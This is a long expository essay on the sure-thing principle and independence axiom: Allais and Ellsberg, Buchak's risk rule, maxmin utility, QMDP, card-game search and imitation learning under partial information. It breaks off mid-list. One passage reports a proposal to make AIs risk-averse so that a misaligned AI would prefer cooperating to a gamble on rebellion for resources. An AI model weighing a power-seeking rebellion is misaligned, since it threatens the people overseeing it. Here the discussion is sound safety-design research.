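Allais meant his problems as an argument about how a rational person may choose, though researchers now mostly cite them as evidence of how people do choose. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, traces the argument to a 1952 conference in Paris, where Allais debated Savage and the economist Paul Samuelson. Hardly anyone there defended expected utility as a description of behaviour. Samuelson called it "rather insignificant" as a description and defended it only as a standard of rational choice, so data on ordinary people would not have refuted him.

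Allais held that rationality requires only that a person rank the options consistently, use objective probabilities where they exist, and prefer any option that offers a better chance of reaching some level of prize and no worse a chance of reaching any other. Someone who chooses A in the first problem and D in the second meets all three requirements. To show that rationality doesn't also require independence, Allais proposed looking at what rational people actually do, and claimed that very prudent people choose A and D.

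It is hard to decide who counts as rational without already assuming whether a rational agent may break the principle. Mongin points to a few experiments from the 1970s that recorded people's reasons as well as their choices, and recommends reviving the method.

Allais gave two reasons for the pattern. The first is that a prudent person may want the guaranteed million in the first problem but go by the average prize in the second, where no prize is guaranteed. The second is that chances can complement each other. Tickets 1 to 11 pay $1 million in both options A and C, but in A the other 89 tickets also pay $1 million, so the eleven complete a guarantee, while in C the other 89 pay nothing. If the eleven tickets are worth more in A than in C, the common consequence matters, contrary to P2. Mongin notes that the second reason is more general, since it can apply when no option is certain, but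 that people are less likely to think of it while choosing.

Samuelson replied that goods complement each other when someone has them together, like bread and butter, whereas only one ticket will be drawn. This is a serious objection to Allais's analogy. But the person choosing holds all 100 chances at once, and it isn't obvious that only the prize on the winning ticket should matter.

### Buchak's risk-weighted rule

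The philosopher Lara Buchak formalizes this kind of prudence in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, an article drawn from her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She contrasts two people who both prefer $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. One needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. The other would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory can explain the second person's choice only by assuming that extra money matters less and less to them, as it does to the first person.

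Buchak's rule keeps the two apart. List an option's possible utilities from worst to best, as u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. The value of the option is then

u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

where P₂ is the probability of getting u₂ or better, P₃ the probability of getting u₃ or better, and so on. The risk function r never falls as the probability rises, and goes from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements over the worst case count for less, and the coin toss for $100 is worth only $25 to someone who values money in proportion to its amount. This particular r has a simple interpretation: the option is worth the expected utility of the worse of two independent draws.

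Give nothing, $1 million and $5 million the utilities 0, 1 and 2. With r(p) = p², the Allais options come out as follows:

| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First problem: A | 1 | 1 |
| First problem: B | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 |
| Second problem: C | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| Second problem: D | 0.10² × 2 | 0.02 |

The person chooses A and D, whereas someone with the same utilities who maximised expected utility would choose B and D. The choices differ because the person does not give every percentage point the same weight. Lowering the chance of winning at least $1 million from 100 to 99 percent reduces the weight on that chance by 0.0199, while lowering it from 11 to 10 percent reduces the weight by only 0.0021.

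In Buchak's view, r measures how willing a person is to risk something worse for a chance of something better. She regards it as neither a belief nor a desire, and she thinks people can rationally differ in it, just as they can in their tastes.

She also uses a result by the economist Matthew Rabin to show how badly expected utility describes ordinary caution. Suppose that someone would decline an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, at any level of wealth. If diminishing utility alone explains this, they must also decline an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large, which almost nobody would do. A person who values money in proportion to its amount and has r(p) = p² declines the small bet, which is worth −$47.50 to them, but accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 once the possible gain exceeds $3,000.

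Repetition weakens the case for this caution. The same person values a series of 100 coin tosses for $100 each at about $4,700, or $47 a toss, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out. An AI agent that makes similar choices thousands of times would therefore act almost as if it maximised the average payoff, provided it evaluated the choices together.

A harder problem is deciding what counts as an outcome. Life after winning a million dollars can go well or badly, so option A guarantees little about how life turns out. If this background uncertainty is independent of the prizes and large compared with the difference they make, Buchak's rule ranks the options almost exactly as expected utility does. With the utilities above, it then favours B. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raised a problem of this kind, and Buchak responds in *Replies to Commentators* (2017). A defender of Buchak's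 rule can treat each prize as having a fixed value, but the rule's advice then depends on how far into the future the outcomes are described.

### Missing information

Buchak's rule doesn't explain the usual choices in Ellsberg's problem. Each bet has only two outcomes, so an agent with a single probability for each colour and a rising r takes the bet that is more likely to win. Ellsberg thought the choices were reasonable because people may have a best estimate of a probability and still know very little about it, and the quality of their information could reasonably affect what they do.

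Savage continued to defend his axioms as a standard, but Zappia, a historian of economics, reports that Savage was willing to consider a more realistic system if his critics could provide one. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler provided one in 1989, well after Savage's death. In their theory, called worst-case or maxmin expected utility, an agent has a set of probability assignments, calculates an act's expected utility under each, and values the act at the lowest result.

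In Ellsberg's urn, let b be the chance of drawing black, which may lie anywhere from 0 to 2/3. If a win has utility 1 and a loss 0, the bets are worth:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| First problem: red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| First problem: black | b | 0 |
| Second problem: red or yellow | 1 − b | 1/3 |
| Second problem: black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The agent bets on red, then on black or yellow. It would make the same choices with any range for b that extends on both sides of 1/3, so it doesn't have to consider such extreme urns.

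This rule makes Allais's idea of complementary chances easy to calculate. A bet on black alone is worth 0 and so is a bet on yellow alone, but together they are worth 2/3, because fewer black balls means more yellow ones. Adding the same yellow payoff to both of Ellsberg's original bets therefore helps the bet on black more than the bet on red. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep a weaker form of independence, in which mixing the same certain outcome into two acts never changes the preference between them, because a certain outcome can't hedge against anything.

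Helzner treats worst-case expected utility as a plausible standard for good decisions, unlike the purely descriptive prospect theory. Nehring (2016) doubts that the Ellsberg choices are just another anomaly. He asks why, if they were, economists would give them a central place in macroeconomic models that otherwise assume strict rationality. But he concedes that treating a dislike of ambiguity as a rational taste has difficulties too, especially in explaining how a person with that taste should choose over time.

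The rule is still very pessimistic when the set of probabilities is wide, since one unlikely urn can determine the choice. It also can't justify the preference for the known urn in Jabarian and Lazarus's two-ball experiment, so an AI agent that copied that choice couldn't defend it as caution about the worst case.

### Levi's reading

Isaac Levi agreed that the Allais and Ellsberg choices can be rational but denied that they break independence. In *The Paradoxes of Allais and Ellsberg* (1986), he instead rejected the assumption that a rational person can rank every pair of options. People may not have settled which probabilities or utilities to use, and Levi thought they should leave those questions open while inquiry continues.

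Each combination of probabilities and utilities that the person hasn't ruled out gives a ranking of the options by expected utility, and each ranking satisfies independence. The person may choose any option that comes first in at least one ranking. If that leaves several options, they may use a secondary criterion, such as security, which means picking the option with the best worst case.

An invented example shows how this could apply to the Allais problems. Suppose a person assigns a utility of 0 to winning nothing and 1 to winning $1 million, but can't narrow down the utility of $5 million beyond a range of 1.05 to 2. If that utility is below 1.1, A is better than B and C is better than D. If it is above 1.1, both rankings reverse. So neither problem has a settled answer. In the first, the person can take A because its worst prize is higher. In the second, the worst prize is nothing for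 both options, so the person is free to take D. Taking A and D doesn't violate P2, because P2 restricts preferences and this person has none in either problem.

For Ellsberg's urn, Levi's theory with security as the secondary criterion gives the same choices as the worst-case rule. Levi's *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999) describes a case where they differ. One bet pays $55 if some event happens and loses $45 if it doesn't. Another pays $55 if the event doesn't happen and loses $45 if it does. The agent considers every probability for the event from 0 to 1, and may also decline to bet.

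Whatever the probability, the average payoffs of the two bets add up to $10, so at least one bet is worth $5 or more. Declining is therefore never the best of the three options, and Levi's theory forbids it. An agent that follows the worst-case rule declines, because either bet might be worth −$45 on average. But if only one bet is offered, declining could be best, and an agent that uses security to choose will decline. So Levi's agent may refuse a bet offered alone but accept the same bet when a second is also offered.

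That would look erratic to anyone who infers preferences from choices. Levi accepts this because he doesn't think a choice between unranked options reveals a preference. The drawback is that pairwise choices, the only kind in the Allais and Ellsberg problems, can't distinguish his theory from a violation of independence. To find out which description fits an AI agent, experimenters would also need to offer it choices among three options. According to an *Editors' Note* on the debate, Teddy Seidenfeld supported Levi's approach by arguing that giving up independence produces an incoherence in sequences of choices that Levi's way of giving up the ranking avoids.

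### Redescribing the outcomes

Defenders of expected utility can also accept the Allais choices without giving up any axiom by describing the outcomes more fully. Ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than ending up with nothing when that was likely from the start. If so, B and D no longer have the same outcome on ticket 1, and P2 doesn't require the choices in the two problems to match.

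The regret may have to be severe. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes, an expected-utility maximiser chooses A over B only if "nothing, with regret" has a utility below −9. If $5 million has a utility of only 1.15, anything below −0.5 is enough.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) formalise this approach in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. In their model, utility depends on both what the chosen option paid and what the rejected one would have paid. They prove that maximising the average of this utility satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including independence, as long as preferences are defined over both payoffs together. Preferences over only the money received may still violate the axioms, and can even form a cycle when the available options change.

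They illustrate it with the common-ratio version of the problem, using a formula from regret theory. The utility of receiving y when the other option would have paid z is

y + 1 − e^(−λ(y − z))

This produces the usual human choices when λ is 0.003 or more, which are the sure $3,000 in the first problem and the 20 percent chance of $4,000 in the second. But at 0.003, receiving nothing when the other option would have paid $4,000 is as bad as losing about $163,000. So regret can produce the pattern, but the example doesn't show that regret of ordinary strength does.

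*Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* (Bradley, 2015) treats Ellsberg's problem similarly. It proposes that people value chances themselves, and that each extra bit of chance may be worth less than the last. Suppose a chance c is worth √c and the urn is equally likely to contain 60 black balls or none. A bet on red is then worth √(1/3), or 0.58, and a bet on black is worth 0.41 on average. In the second problem, black or yellow is worth 0.82 and red or yellow 0.79. The person therefore makes Ellsberg's choices despite having definite probabilities. The proposal doesn't help with the two-ball bet, where the unknown urn never offers a smaller chance than the known one.

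The standing objection to redescription is that it can explain away every apparent violation. If any difference in how an outcome feels makes it a different outcome, P2 no longer rules out anything. The philosopher John Broome replies that two outcomes should count as different only when it is rational to prefer one to the other. P2 then rules out some preferences again, but people who disagree about the Allais choices will probably also disagree about whether it is rational to care about the regret.

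Savage's framework creates a more technical difficulty for redescription. For any outcome, the framework includes an act that gives that outcome in every state. But an option that is itself the certain million cannot be certain to give "nothing, after turning down a certain million". Buchak also rejects redescription, because she thinks that many people care about the overall shape of a gamble and not about some extra feature of its prizes.

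The designer of an AI agent can often check whether a redescription is true. With the graders' bonus for answers that can't leave the client with nothing, for example, the designer can find the extra feature in the reward. The designer can also test for regret. If an agent's Allais choices depend on regret about what it would have won, they should change when the agent knows it will never find out what the rejected option would have paid.

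### Agents built to break the principle

Some engineers deliberately give agents objectives that violate P2, usually because an agent with a good average return can still cause rare disasters. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning trains a policy on a measure of return that gives extra weight to bad results. A common choice is conditional value at risk, the average over a set fraction of the worst outcomes. Bank regulators apply the same measure to the worst 2.5 percent of trading outcomes when they set capital requirements.

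An agent that maximises the average of the worst half of its outcomes must choose between two acts. An event E has probability 1/2. If E happens, the first act pays 0 or 10 with equal chance and the second pays 4. If E doesn't happen, both acts pay the same amount.

| Act | Both pay 100 off E | Both pay 3 off E |
|---|---|---|
| First: 0 or 10 on E | 5 | 1.5 |
| Second: 4 on E | 4 | 3 |

When the common consequence is 100, the worst half of each act's outcomes is the outcomes on E. These average 5 for the first act and 4 for the second, so the agent picks the first. When the common consequence is 3, the first act's worst half contains its zeros and some of the threes, while the second act's contains only threes. The agent therefore switches to the second act, which violates P2.

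An agent that ranks acts by the average of their worst half of outcomes can also show the disjunction effect. Suppose E has an even chance of happening. One act pays 10 if E happens and 2 if it doesn't. Another pays 8 or 12 with equal chance if E happens, and 1 or 7 with equal chance if it doesn't. The agent prefers the first act if it learns that E happened, by 10 to 8, and also if it learns that E didn't, by 2 to 1. Without the news it prefers the second, by 4 to 2, because the worst half of the second act's outcomes is 1 and 7, while the first's is all twos. The agent has calculated its objective correctly each time, though a human participant who gave the same answers would seem to have failed to think through the cases.

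This objective is a special case of both theories of rational violation. It is Buchak's rule with utility equal to the payoff and r(p) equal to zero up to one half and 2p − 1 above it. It is also the worst-case rule applied to the set of all probability assignments that at most double the chance of any outcome. However, an agent that maximises the average of a concave utility of its return is also risk-averse, and it satisfies independence and therefore P2.

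Robust reinforcement learning applies Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule more directly, with policies as the acts. A robot trained in simulation may face more friction or have a weaker motor in the real world. Engineers therefore specify a set of possible models of the robot and its surroundings, and look for the policy whose worst expected return across these models is highest.

A trained policy's violation of P2 may therefore be the result its designers wanted. This does not prove that breaking P2 is rational, because an engineer who maximises expected utility might choose a worst-case objective simply because the simulator is unreliable and the objective works well in practice.

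Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, develops the worst-case idea into a general theory of learning agents. They start from the problem that an agent is much smaller than the world it lives in, so the true description of the world probably isn't among its hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe only part of the world, such as the rule that every second digit in a sequence is zero, and leave the rest unspecified. The agent then looks for a policy that does well however the unspecified part turns out.

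Technically, each hypothesis is a set of pairs. A pair consists of weights m(s) on the states and a constant c, and the value of an act f is the minimum, over all the pairs, of

Σ m(s) × u(f(s)) + c

When the agent learns that an event has happened, it drops the states outside the event. It also adds to c the utility its plan would have given in those states, weighted by m, and then rescales the results.

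In Ellsberg's urn, suppose the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. If yellow would have paid nothing, red is worth 1/3 and black 0 before rescaling, so the agent prefers red. If yellow would have paid $100, the agent adds 2/3 − b to both bets. Red is then worth 1 − b, which may be as low as 1/3, while black is worth 2/3, so the agent prefers black. Its preference depends on what it would have won in a case that it knows didn't occur. Savage designed P2 to rule out that dependence, but here the dependence makes the agent dynamically consistent by keeping it to its original plan.

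### Which risk attitudes AI agents should have

If rational people can differ in how they treat risk, someone has to decide whose attitude an AI agent should use. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a Rethink Priorities report, addresses this question for agents that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. It distinguishes a Proxy, which learns its user's attitudes, from an Off-the-Shelf Tool, which comes with a fixed attitude that users can select. A faithful Proxy for a client with Buchak's r(p) = p² would choose A and D for the client, and correcting those choices would mean overruling the client.

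It is hard to find out what a client's attitude to risk is. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that real behaviour is a more valid guide than hypothetical choices, and that track records and people's general self-descriptions are more reliable than their choices between lotteries. They therefore suggest that matching users to a few ready-made risk classes may work better than learning from each user's choices. The evidence on random error supports this suggestion, because a Proxy that learned from a few answers to Allais-style questions could easily treat a slip as a considered attitude and then apply it consistently.

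A different proposal is to make AI systems cautious about their own resources, for safety's sake. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI, recommends training them towards the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how cautious it is. Suppose that α is 0.01 and a misaligned AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of winning it unlimited resources and otherwise leaves it with nothing. It would rather cooperate for a 51 percent chance of about $394.

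Forethought chose this function over rules like Buchak's partly because it satisfies independence, which protects an AI from the usual schemes for exploiting inconsistent agents and gives a reflective AI less reason to abandon the function. The function is also bounded, and an AI that follows it doesn't become more willing to take risks as it gets richer.

The proposal treats Rabin's result as an advantage. An agent with an α of 0.01 declines an even chance of losing $70 or gaining any amount, however large. Forethought accepts that the function models human preferences badly, but a developer might want exactly this refusal in an AI that could attempt to seize power. The proposal concerns resources that the AI itself controls, so it doesn't conflict with using a client's attitude to risk to manage the client's money.

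Training may not produce this caution at high stakes, because in practice developers can train only on small gambles. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) study how Qwen3-8B, a small open model made to choose cautiously at low stakes, chooses at astronomically high ones. A model that stayed cautious at every scale could still break P2, since choosing the safer option in each problem doesn't show whether its caution comes from a curved utility function or from something like Buchak's r. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to vary the common consequence.

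## When an agent with partial information only seems to break the principle

An agent with a worst-case objective can really break the sure-thing principle. Other agents only seem to break it, because they can't see the whole state. Such an agent may choose one option whenever someone tells it the state, whichever state that is, and a different option when nobody does. This pattern matches the disjunction effect, but it can be the best policy available to an agent with partial information. In that case, training the agent out of it would make the agent worse.

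### Planning with beliefs

The usual model of this situation is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step the agent acts, receives a reward and gets an observation that depends on a hidden state, which may itself change after the action. The agent keeps track of what it has seen in a belief b, which gives each state a probability. After action a and observation o, its new belief in a state s′ is proportional to

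P(o | a, s′) × Σ b(s) P(s′ | s, a)

where the sum runs over the states the agent might have been in before. Suppose a delivery robot thinks a road is as likely to be flooded as dry, and its sensor is right 80 percent of the time. After a "flooded" reading, its belief that the road is flooded rises from 50 to 80 percent.

*BetaZero* (2023), which presents a planner for long tasks of this kind, explains the standard next step, which is to treat the belief as if it were the state. The agent always knows its own belief, so the new problem has nothing hidden in it. The value of a belief is

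V(b) = max over a of { Σ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) V(b after a and o) }

where R is the immediate reward and γ discounts later ones. The maximum stands outside the averages because the agent has to choose one action for all the states it can't tell apart.

Solving this equation exactly is usually impractical. With two states, a belief is a single number between 0 and 1, but with a thousand states it takes 999 numbers. Planners therefore use shortcuts, and a popular one leads to the same mistake as a careless reading of the sure-thing principle.

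### The QMDP approximation

Michael Littman and colleagues introduced the shortcut, called QMDP, in 1995. It has three steps:

1. Pretend that the agent can always see the state, and calculate V(s), the best return it could then get from each state.
2. For each state and action, add the immediate reward to the value of the states that may follow: Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).
3. Average these values over the agent's actual belief, and take the action with the highest average.

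The method accounts for the agent's uncertainty only in the third step. According to *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014), it assumes that all partial observability disappears after one time step.

For example, an agent stands outside a building with two rooms. One holds a prize and the other a trap, and the agent thinks each arrangement equally likely. If it enters, it must pick a room. The prize is worth 10, the trap −20, and staying out 6.

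| Plan | Prize on the left | Prize on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter, go left | 10 | −20 | −5 |
| Enter, go right | −20 | 10 | −5 |
| Stay out | 6 | 6 | 6 |

An agent enters and collects 10 if it knows where the prize is, wherever that is, and stays out if it doesn't know. An experimenter who recorded only whether the agent entered would see a textbook disjunction effect, because the agent enters when either state is known but not when the state is unknown.

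The agent hasn't broken the principle, though. The principle applies only when the same act is available with and without the information. "Enter and pick the right room" means going left in one state and right in the other, and the uninformed agent can't follow that plan. It can only plan to enter and go left or to enter and go right. Each of these plans is better than staying out in at most one state, so the principle doesn't require the agent to enter.

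An agent using QMDP does enter. In the first step, the method assumes that the agent will know where the prize is, so entering is valued at 10 in each state and averages 10, which is more than the 6 for staying out. Once the agent is inside, each room is worth −5. Its estimate has dropped by 15 although it has learned nothing, and it ends up 11 points worse off on average than if it had stayed out. QMDP enters at any level of confidence, but entering is worthwhile only if the agent's chance q of choosing the right room is at least 87 percent, since 30q − 20 has to exceed 6.

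QMDP's values are upper bounds on the true ones. It chooses the best later action separately in each state and then averages, and an average of maximums can't be lower than the maximum of the averages. As a result, it overrates options that leave a difficult choice for later.

Engineers still use the method because it is fast. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) applies it to real-time autonomous driving. The planner samples scenarios, each of which fixes how the other road users will behave, and after the first action it can plan for every scenario in parallel. This is probably a reasonable approximation on the road, where it often becomes clear within a second or two whether another driver will give way. The approximation is poor if the agent has to act to get the information it lacks, or never gets it.

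### Clairvoyance and card games

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook describes the same error in games with hidden cards and calls it "averaging over clairvoyance". *Stochastic and Partially Observable Games*, a course page that follows the textbook, explains that the method treats the deal as the only random event and assumes both players can see everything afterwards.

Russell and Norvig's lecture slides, *Game playing*, give an example with two roads. Road A leads to a small heap of gold. Road B leads to a fork, where one branch leads to a mound of jewels and on the other a bus kills you. Road B is best if you know that the jewels are on the left, and also if you know that they're on the right. If you don't know which side they're on, taking road B means guessing between the jewels and the bus.

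The slides first give the rule "if an action is optimal for all deals, it's optimal", and later explain that the intuition behind it is wrong. This merely appears to reject the sure-thing principle. The rule fails only because "take road B" is an unfinished plan that doesn't specify which way to turn at the fork. If one complete plan were best in every deal, it would also be best without knowing the deal.

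GIB, a bridge program from around 2000, ran into this problem in practice. To choose a card, it dealt the unseen cards at random many times, in ways consistent with the bidding and the play so far. It then worked out the best play in each deal with all four hands visible, and chose the card with the highest total score. *GIB* (2011) gives an example in which the contract depends on who holds a missing queen:

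| Line of play | When it works | Success rate the method assigns |
|---|---|---|
| A | West has the queen | 50% |
| B | East has the queen | 50% |
| C | Puts off the guess until later | 100% |
| D | Works whoever has the queen | 100% |

The program chooses at random between C and D. If it learns nothing more before it has to guess, C actually succeeds only half the time, so the program makes its contract in 75 percent of such deals. Always choosing D would make it in all of them.

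Frank and Basin (1996) argued in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* that sampling deals must lead to weaker play, however many deals a program samples, because of two separate problems, now called strategy fusion and non-locality. Strategy fusion is the error in line C, where the program combines strategies for different deals into one that it couldn't carry out without seeing the cards. Non-locality arises because better-informed opponents can steer the play, so reaching a position is evidence about what they hold.

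These errors can make a program fail often on problems that experts choose because they are instructive. Frank, Basin and Matsubara (1998), in *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games*, tested programs on a database of bridge problems. Sampling solved 66 percent of them, and a method that Frank and colleagues designed to avoid the errors solved over 95 percent. Their method also exposed five mistakes in the expert text that the problems came from.

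These defects seem to do less harm in ordinary play. *GIB* reports that card play based on sampling was roughly as good as a human expert's, and that every other competitive bridge program switched to similar methods. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) notes that this kind of search plays bridge and the German card game skat strongly despite its defects. This is probably because each trick reveals more cards, so the assumption that the uncertainty will soon be gone is close to true.

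In Gin Rummy, a search program that plans as if its guess about the hidden cards were correct does much worse than one that sees them. *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani, 2026) tested search programs against a fixed rule-based expert. A program that dealt the hidden cards at random before each simulated game never won more than 26 percent of its games. The same search with the true cards visible won 41 percent with 10 simulated games per move and 85 percent with 120. Most of that gap may come from the advantage of seeing the opponent's hand, so it doesn't measure strategy fusion. But lack of information can't fully explain the weaker program's results, because the expert never models the hidden cards and still won about three quarters of the games.

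Several remedies make the program plan with what the player will know. *MAPLE* (2026) describes one that builds a single search tree for all the sampled deals and uses one node for all positions that look the same to the player. This reduces the inconsistency between separate searches. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) keeps the separate deals but assumes that the cards become visible only several moves later. This helps most in games with a lot of strategy fusion.

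### Learning from a teacher that sees more

An agent can also learn the error in training. Developers often train a teacher policy in a simulator where it can see the full state, then train a student to imitate the teacher using only the observations the student will have in the real world. In the building example, the teacher always enters because it can see where the prize is. A student that copies the teacher also always enters, but then goes left or right at random and averages −5.

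Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, use a version of a well-known problem with a tiger behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 1, and opening the other gives 0. The student can also listen, which reveals where the tiger is but reduces the reward by 0.1. The teacher is given the tiger's location, so it never listens. A student that imitates the teacher therefore opens a door at random and gets an average reward of 0.5, when it could get 0.9 by listening first.

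Imitation can fail even when there is no information to gather. In a second version, the student can't listen, and the safe door pays 2 if it is the left one and 1 if it is the right one. Copying the teacher still means picking at random, which earns 0.75 on average, while always opening the left door earns 1. The teacher's choices show which door is better in each state but not by how much, and an agent that doesn't know the state needs to know both.

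*Guided Policy Optimization* trains the teacher and student policies together and repeatedly adjusts the teacher towards behaviour the student can imitate. *RAIL* (2026) restricts the teacher from the start to information that the student could recover from its own observations.

Language models now learn in a similar way. In on-policy self-distillation, a model writes an answer and learns from a teacher, which is a copy of the same model that has seen the reference solution. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) had a model with 1.7 billion parameters continue from failed attempts. The teacher recovered in 77 percent of cases and the student, which had not seen the reference solution, in 37 percent. When the teacher was given an unrelated solution instead, it recovered in 32 percent, so its advantage came from the content of the reference.

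The paper also proves what the best possible imitator does. If z is what the student sees and r is what only the teacher sees, the student's ideal probabilities are the teacher's, averaged over r:

p(a | z) = Σ P(r | z) q(a | z, r)

The remaining error equals the amount of information the teacher's action carries about r, and no amount of student training can remove it. The student also ends up at least as uncertain as the teacher is on average.

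In the building example, this result means that the damage can easily go unnoticed. The teacher enters in both states, so its decision to enter doesn't depend on where the prize is, and the student can copy it perfectly. The measured error appears only when the student chooses a room, one step after it made the mistake of entering, which lost it the 6 points.

Two other papers report related problems in trained models. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) finds that a teacher with the full solution to a mathematics problem puts weight on next words that are implausible for the student, which can encourage shortcuts in place of step-by-step reasoning. *Look Before You LEAP* (2026) is closer to the tiger problem. Its student is a small model that reads images, and its teacher is a copy of that model that also sees a close-up of the relevant part. Imitation made the student call its tools less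 often, because the teacher already has the close-up and never demonstrates how to get one.

### Uncertainty about the environment

An agent may have partial information even when it can observe everything around it. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in zoos it has never visited. It can read a hand-drawn map at the entrance or peek through the enclosure windows. Peeking works 95 percent of the time. In the training zoos, the robot can learn the maps perfectly, so reading them is the best policy. In new zoos it may misread the maps, and if it misreads more than 5 percent of them, it should peek instead.

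The map has all the information needed to locate the otters, but the robot doesn't know the correct way to read maps. Whichever way is correct, a robot that knew it would do better to read the map than to peek, but a robot that doesn't know it may do better to peek.

Ghosh and colleagues prove the general point with two equally likely environments and three actions:

| Action | Environment A | Environment B | Average |
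|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch 1 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Switch 2 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |

Staying is suboptimal in both environments, but it is the best policy for an agent that doesn't know which one it is in. The proof covers only policies without memory. In an episode of two or more steps, an agent that could remember its first reward would do better to try one of the switches than to stay. It would lose 0.5 on average at the first step and then earn 1 at every later step.

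Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a policy can be optimal in nearly every environment and still do badly on average. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 in 99 percent of environments and −199 in the rest. Always taking it is optimal in that 99 percent, but it loses 1 point per step on average, twice as much as choosing at random between that action and one that earns nothing. This is why the sure-thing principle requires the preference to hold in every state. If a single policy is optimal in every possible environment, though, they agree that the agent can follow it, which applies the principle correctly by treating whole policies as the acts.

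Standard training produces the corresponding mistakes. In one experiment, an agent had to guess what an image of clothing showed. It lost a point for each wrong guess and could keep guessing until it was right. When the trained agent guessed wrong on a new image, it kept repeating the same answer, because it had learned the labels of the training images and its first guess on those was always correct. Trying the labels in order from most to least likely scored better on new images.

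To address this, Ghosh and colleagues train four policies on different samples of the training levels and penalise differences between them, so that they converge on behaviour that works whichever policy fits the environment. On new levels of four video games, this method did better than a standard one in three games and about as well in the fourth.

### The miners puzzle

A philosophical puzzle that Derek Parfit took from Donald Regan has the same structure. In the version in *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010), ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, and floodwater is coming. There are enough sandbags to block one shaft, which would send all the water into the other.

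| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 saved | none saved |
| Block shaft B | none saved | 10 saved |
| Block neither | 9 saved | 9 saved |

If the two shafts are equally likely, blocking one saves five miners on average, so the rescuers should block neither. Yet it also seems true that if the miners are in A, the rescuers should block A, and if the miners are in B, they should block B. The miners are in one or the other, so it seems to follow that the rescuers should block one of the shafts.

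One response is that people ought to do whatever is best given all the facts, known or not, but Kolodny and MacFarlane reply that this doesn't help someone decide what to do. On that view, a driver ought to speed through a blind junction whenever no car happens to be coming. But what the driver should do depends on how bad a collision would be, and would be different if the only danger were a mud puddle. The right choice in the miners puzzle also depends on the numbers. If the rescuers were more than 90 percent sure that the miners were in A, blocking A would save more than nine on average.

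Kolodny and MacFarlane's drastic solution is to keep all the premises and give up the general validity of modus ponens, the rule that lets someone conclude B from A and "if A, then B". Others distinguish an "ought" based on all the facts from one based on the available evidence. Kolodny and MacFarlane think this distinction fails to make sense of advice. When an adviser who knows where the miners are tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block A", the adviser seems to be disagreeing with them rather than using "ought" in a different sense.

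We can apply the sure-thing principle without settling this dispute, because the principle compares acts and doesn't depend on what "ought" means. Blocking A is better than blocking neither only if the miners are in A, and blocking B is better only if they are in B. Blocking neither seems to violate the principle because "block a shaft" is being treated as one option.

### When information is worth paying for

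The rescuers would obviously like to know where the miners are. For an agent that maximises expected return, the most it should pay to learn the state before acting is

Σ b(s) max Q(s, f) − max Σ b(s) Q(s, f)

where f ranges over the complete plans open to it without the information. The first term is what it can expect if it chooses after learning the state, and the second is what it can expect if it chooses now. In the building example the difference is 10 − 6 = 4. For the rescuers it is one miner.

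Free information can't lower this agent's expected return, provided that getting it changes nothing else, because the agent can ignore it. Information has value only if it might change what the agent does. If a sensor outside the building is right 80 percent of the time, entering would be worth only 4 after either reading, so the agent would stay out regardless and the sensor is worth nothing. If the sensor is right 90 percent of the time, entering is worth 7, and a reading is worth up to 1 to the agent.

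QMDP gets this wrong in two ways. If the agent can pay 1 to learn where the prize is, QMDP values paying and then entering at 9, but values entering immediately at 10, because it assumes that the knowledge will arrive anyway. *Lifting Model Sampling for General Game Playing* describes the corresponding criticism that programs that sample hidden states assign zero value to information. QMDP will also accept a penalty for a delay that reveals nothing. Suppose that the agent in the tiger problem could wait, with a penalty of 0.1, without hearing anything. Opening a door now has a value of 0.5, and QMDP gives waiting a value of 0.9, so the agent waits. Since it has learned nothing, it faces the same choice again and keeps waiting indefinitely.

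People who pay to wait may be making a similar mistake. The $5 fee in the Hawaii problem makes sense for some students, but knowing the exam result has no value for a student who would buy the trip whether they passed or failed. That student, the kind Tversky and Shafir had in mind, ends up $5 worse off by paying the fee and then buying the trip than by buying it at once.

### A rule for telling real violations from apparent ones

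To find out whether an agent has really broken the everyday form of the principle, an experimenter can take three steps:

1. Write out each option to the end of the episode, including what the agent would do after everything it might observe.
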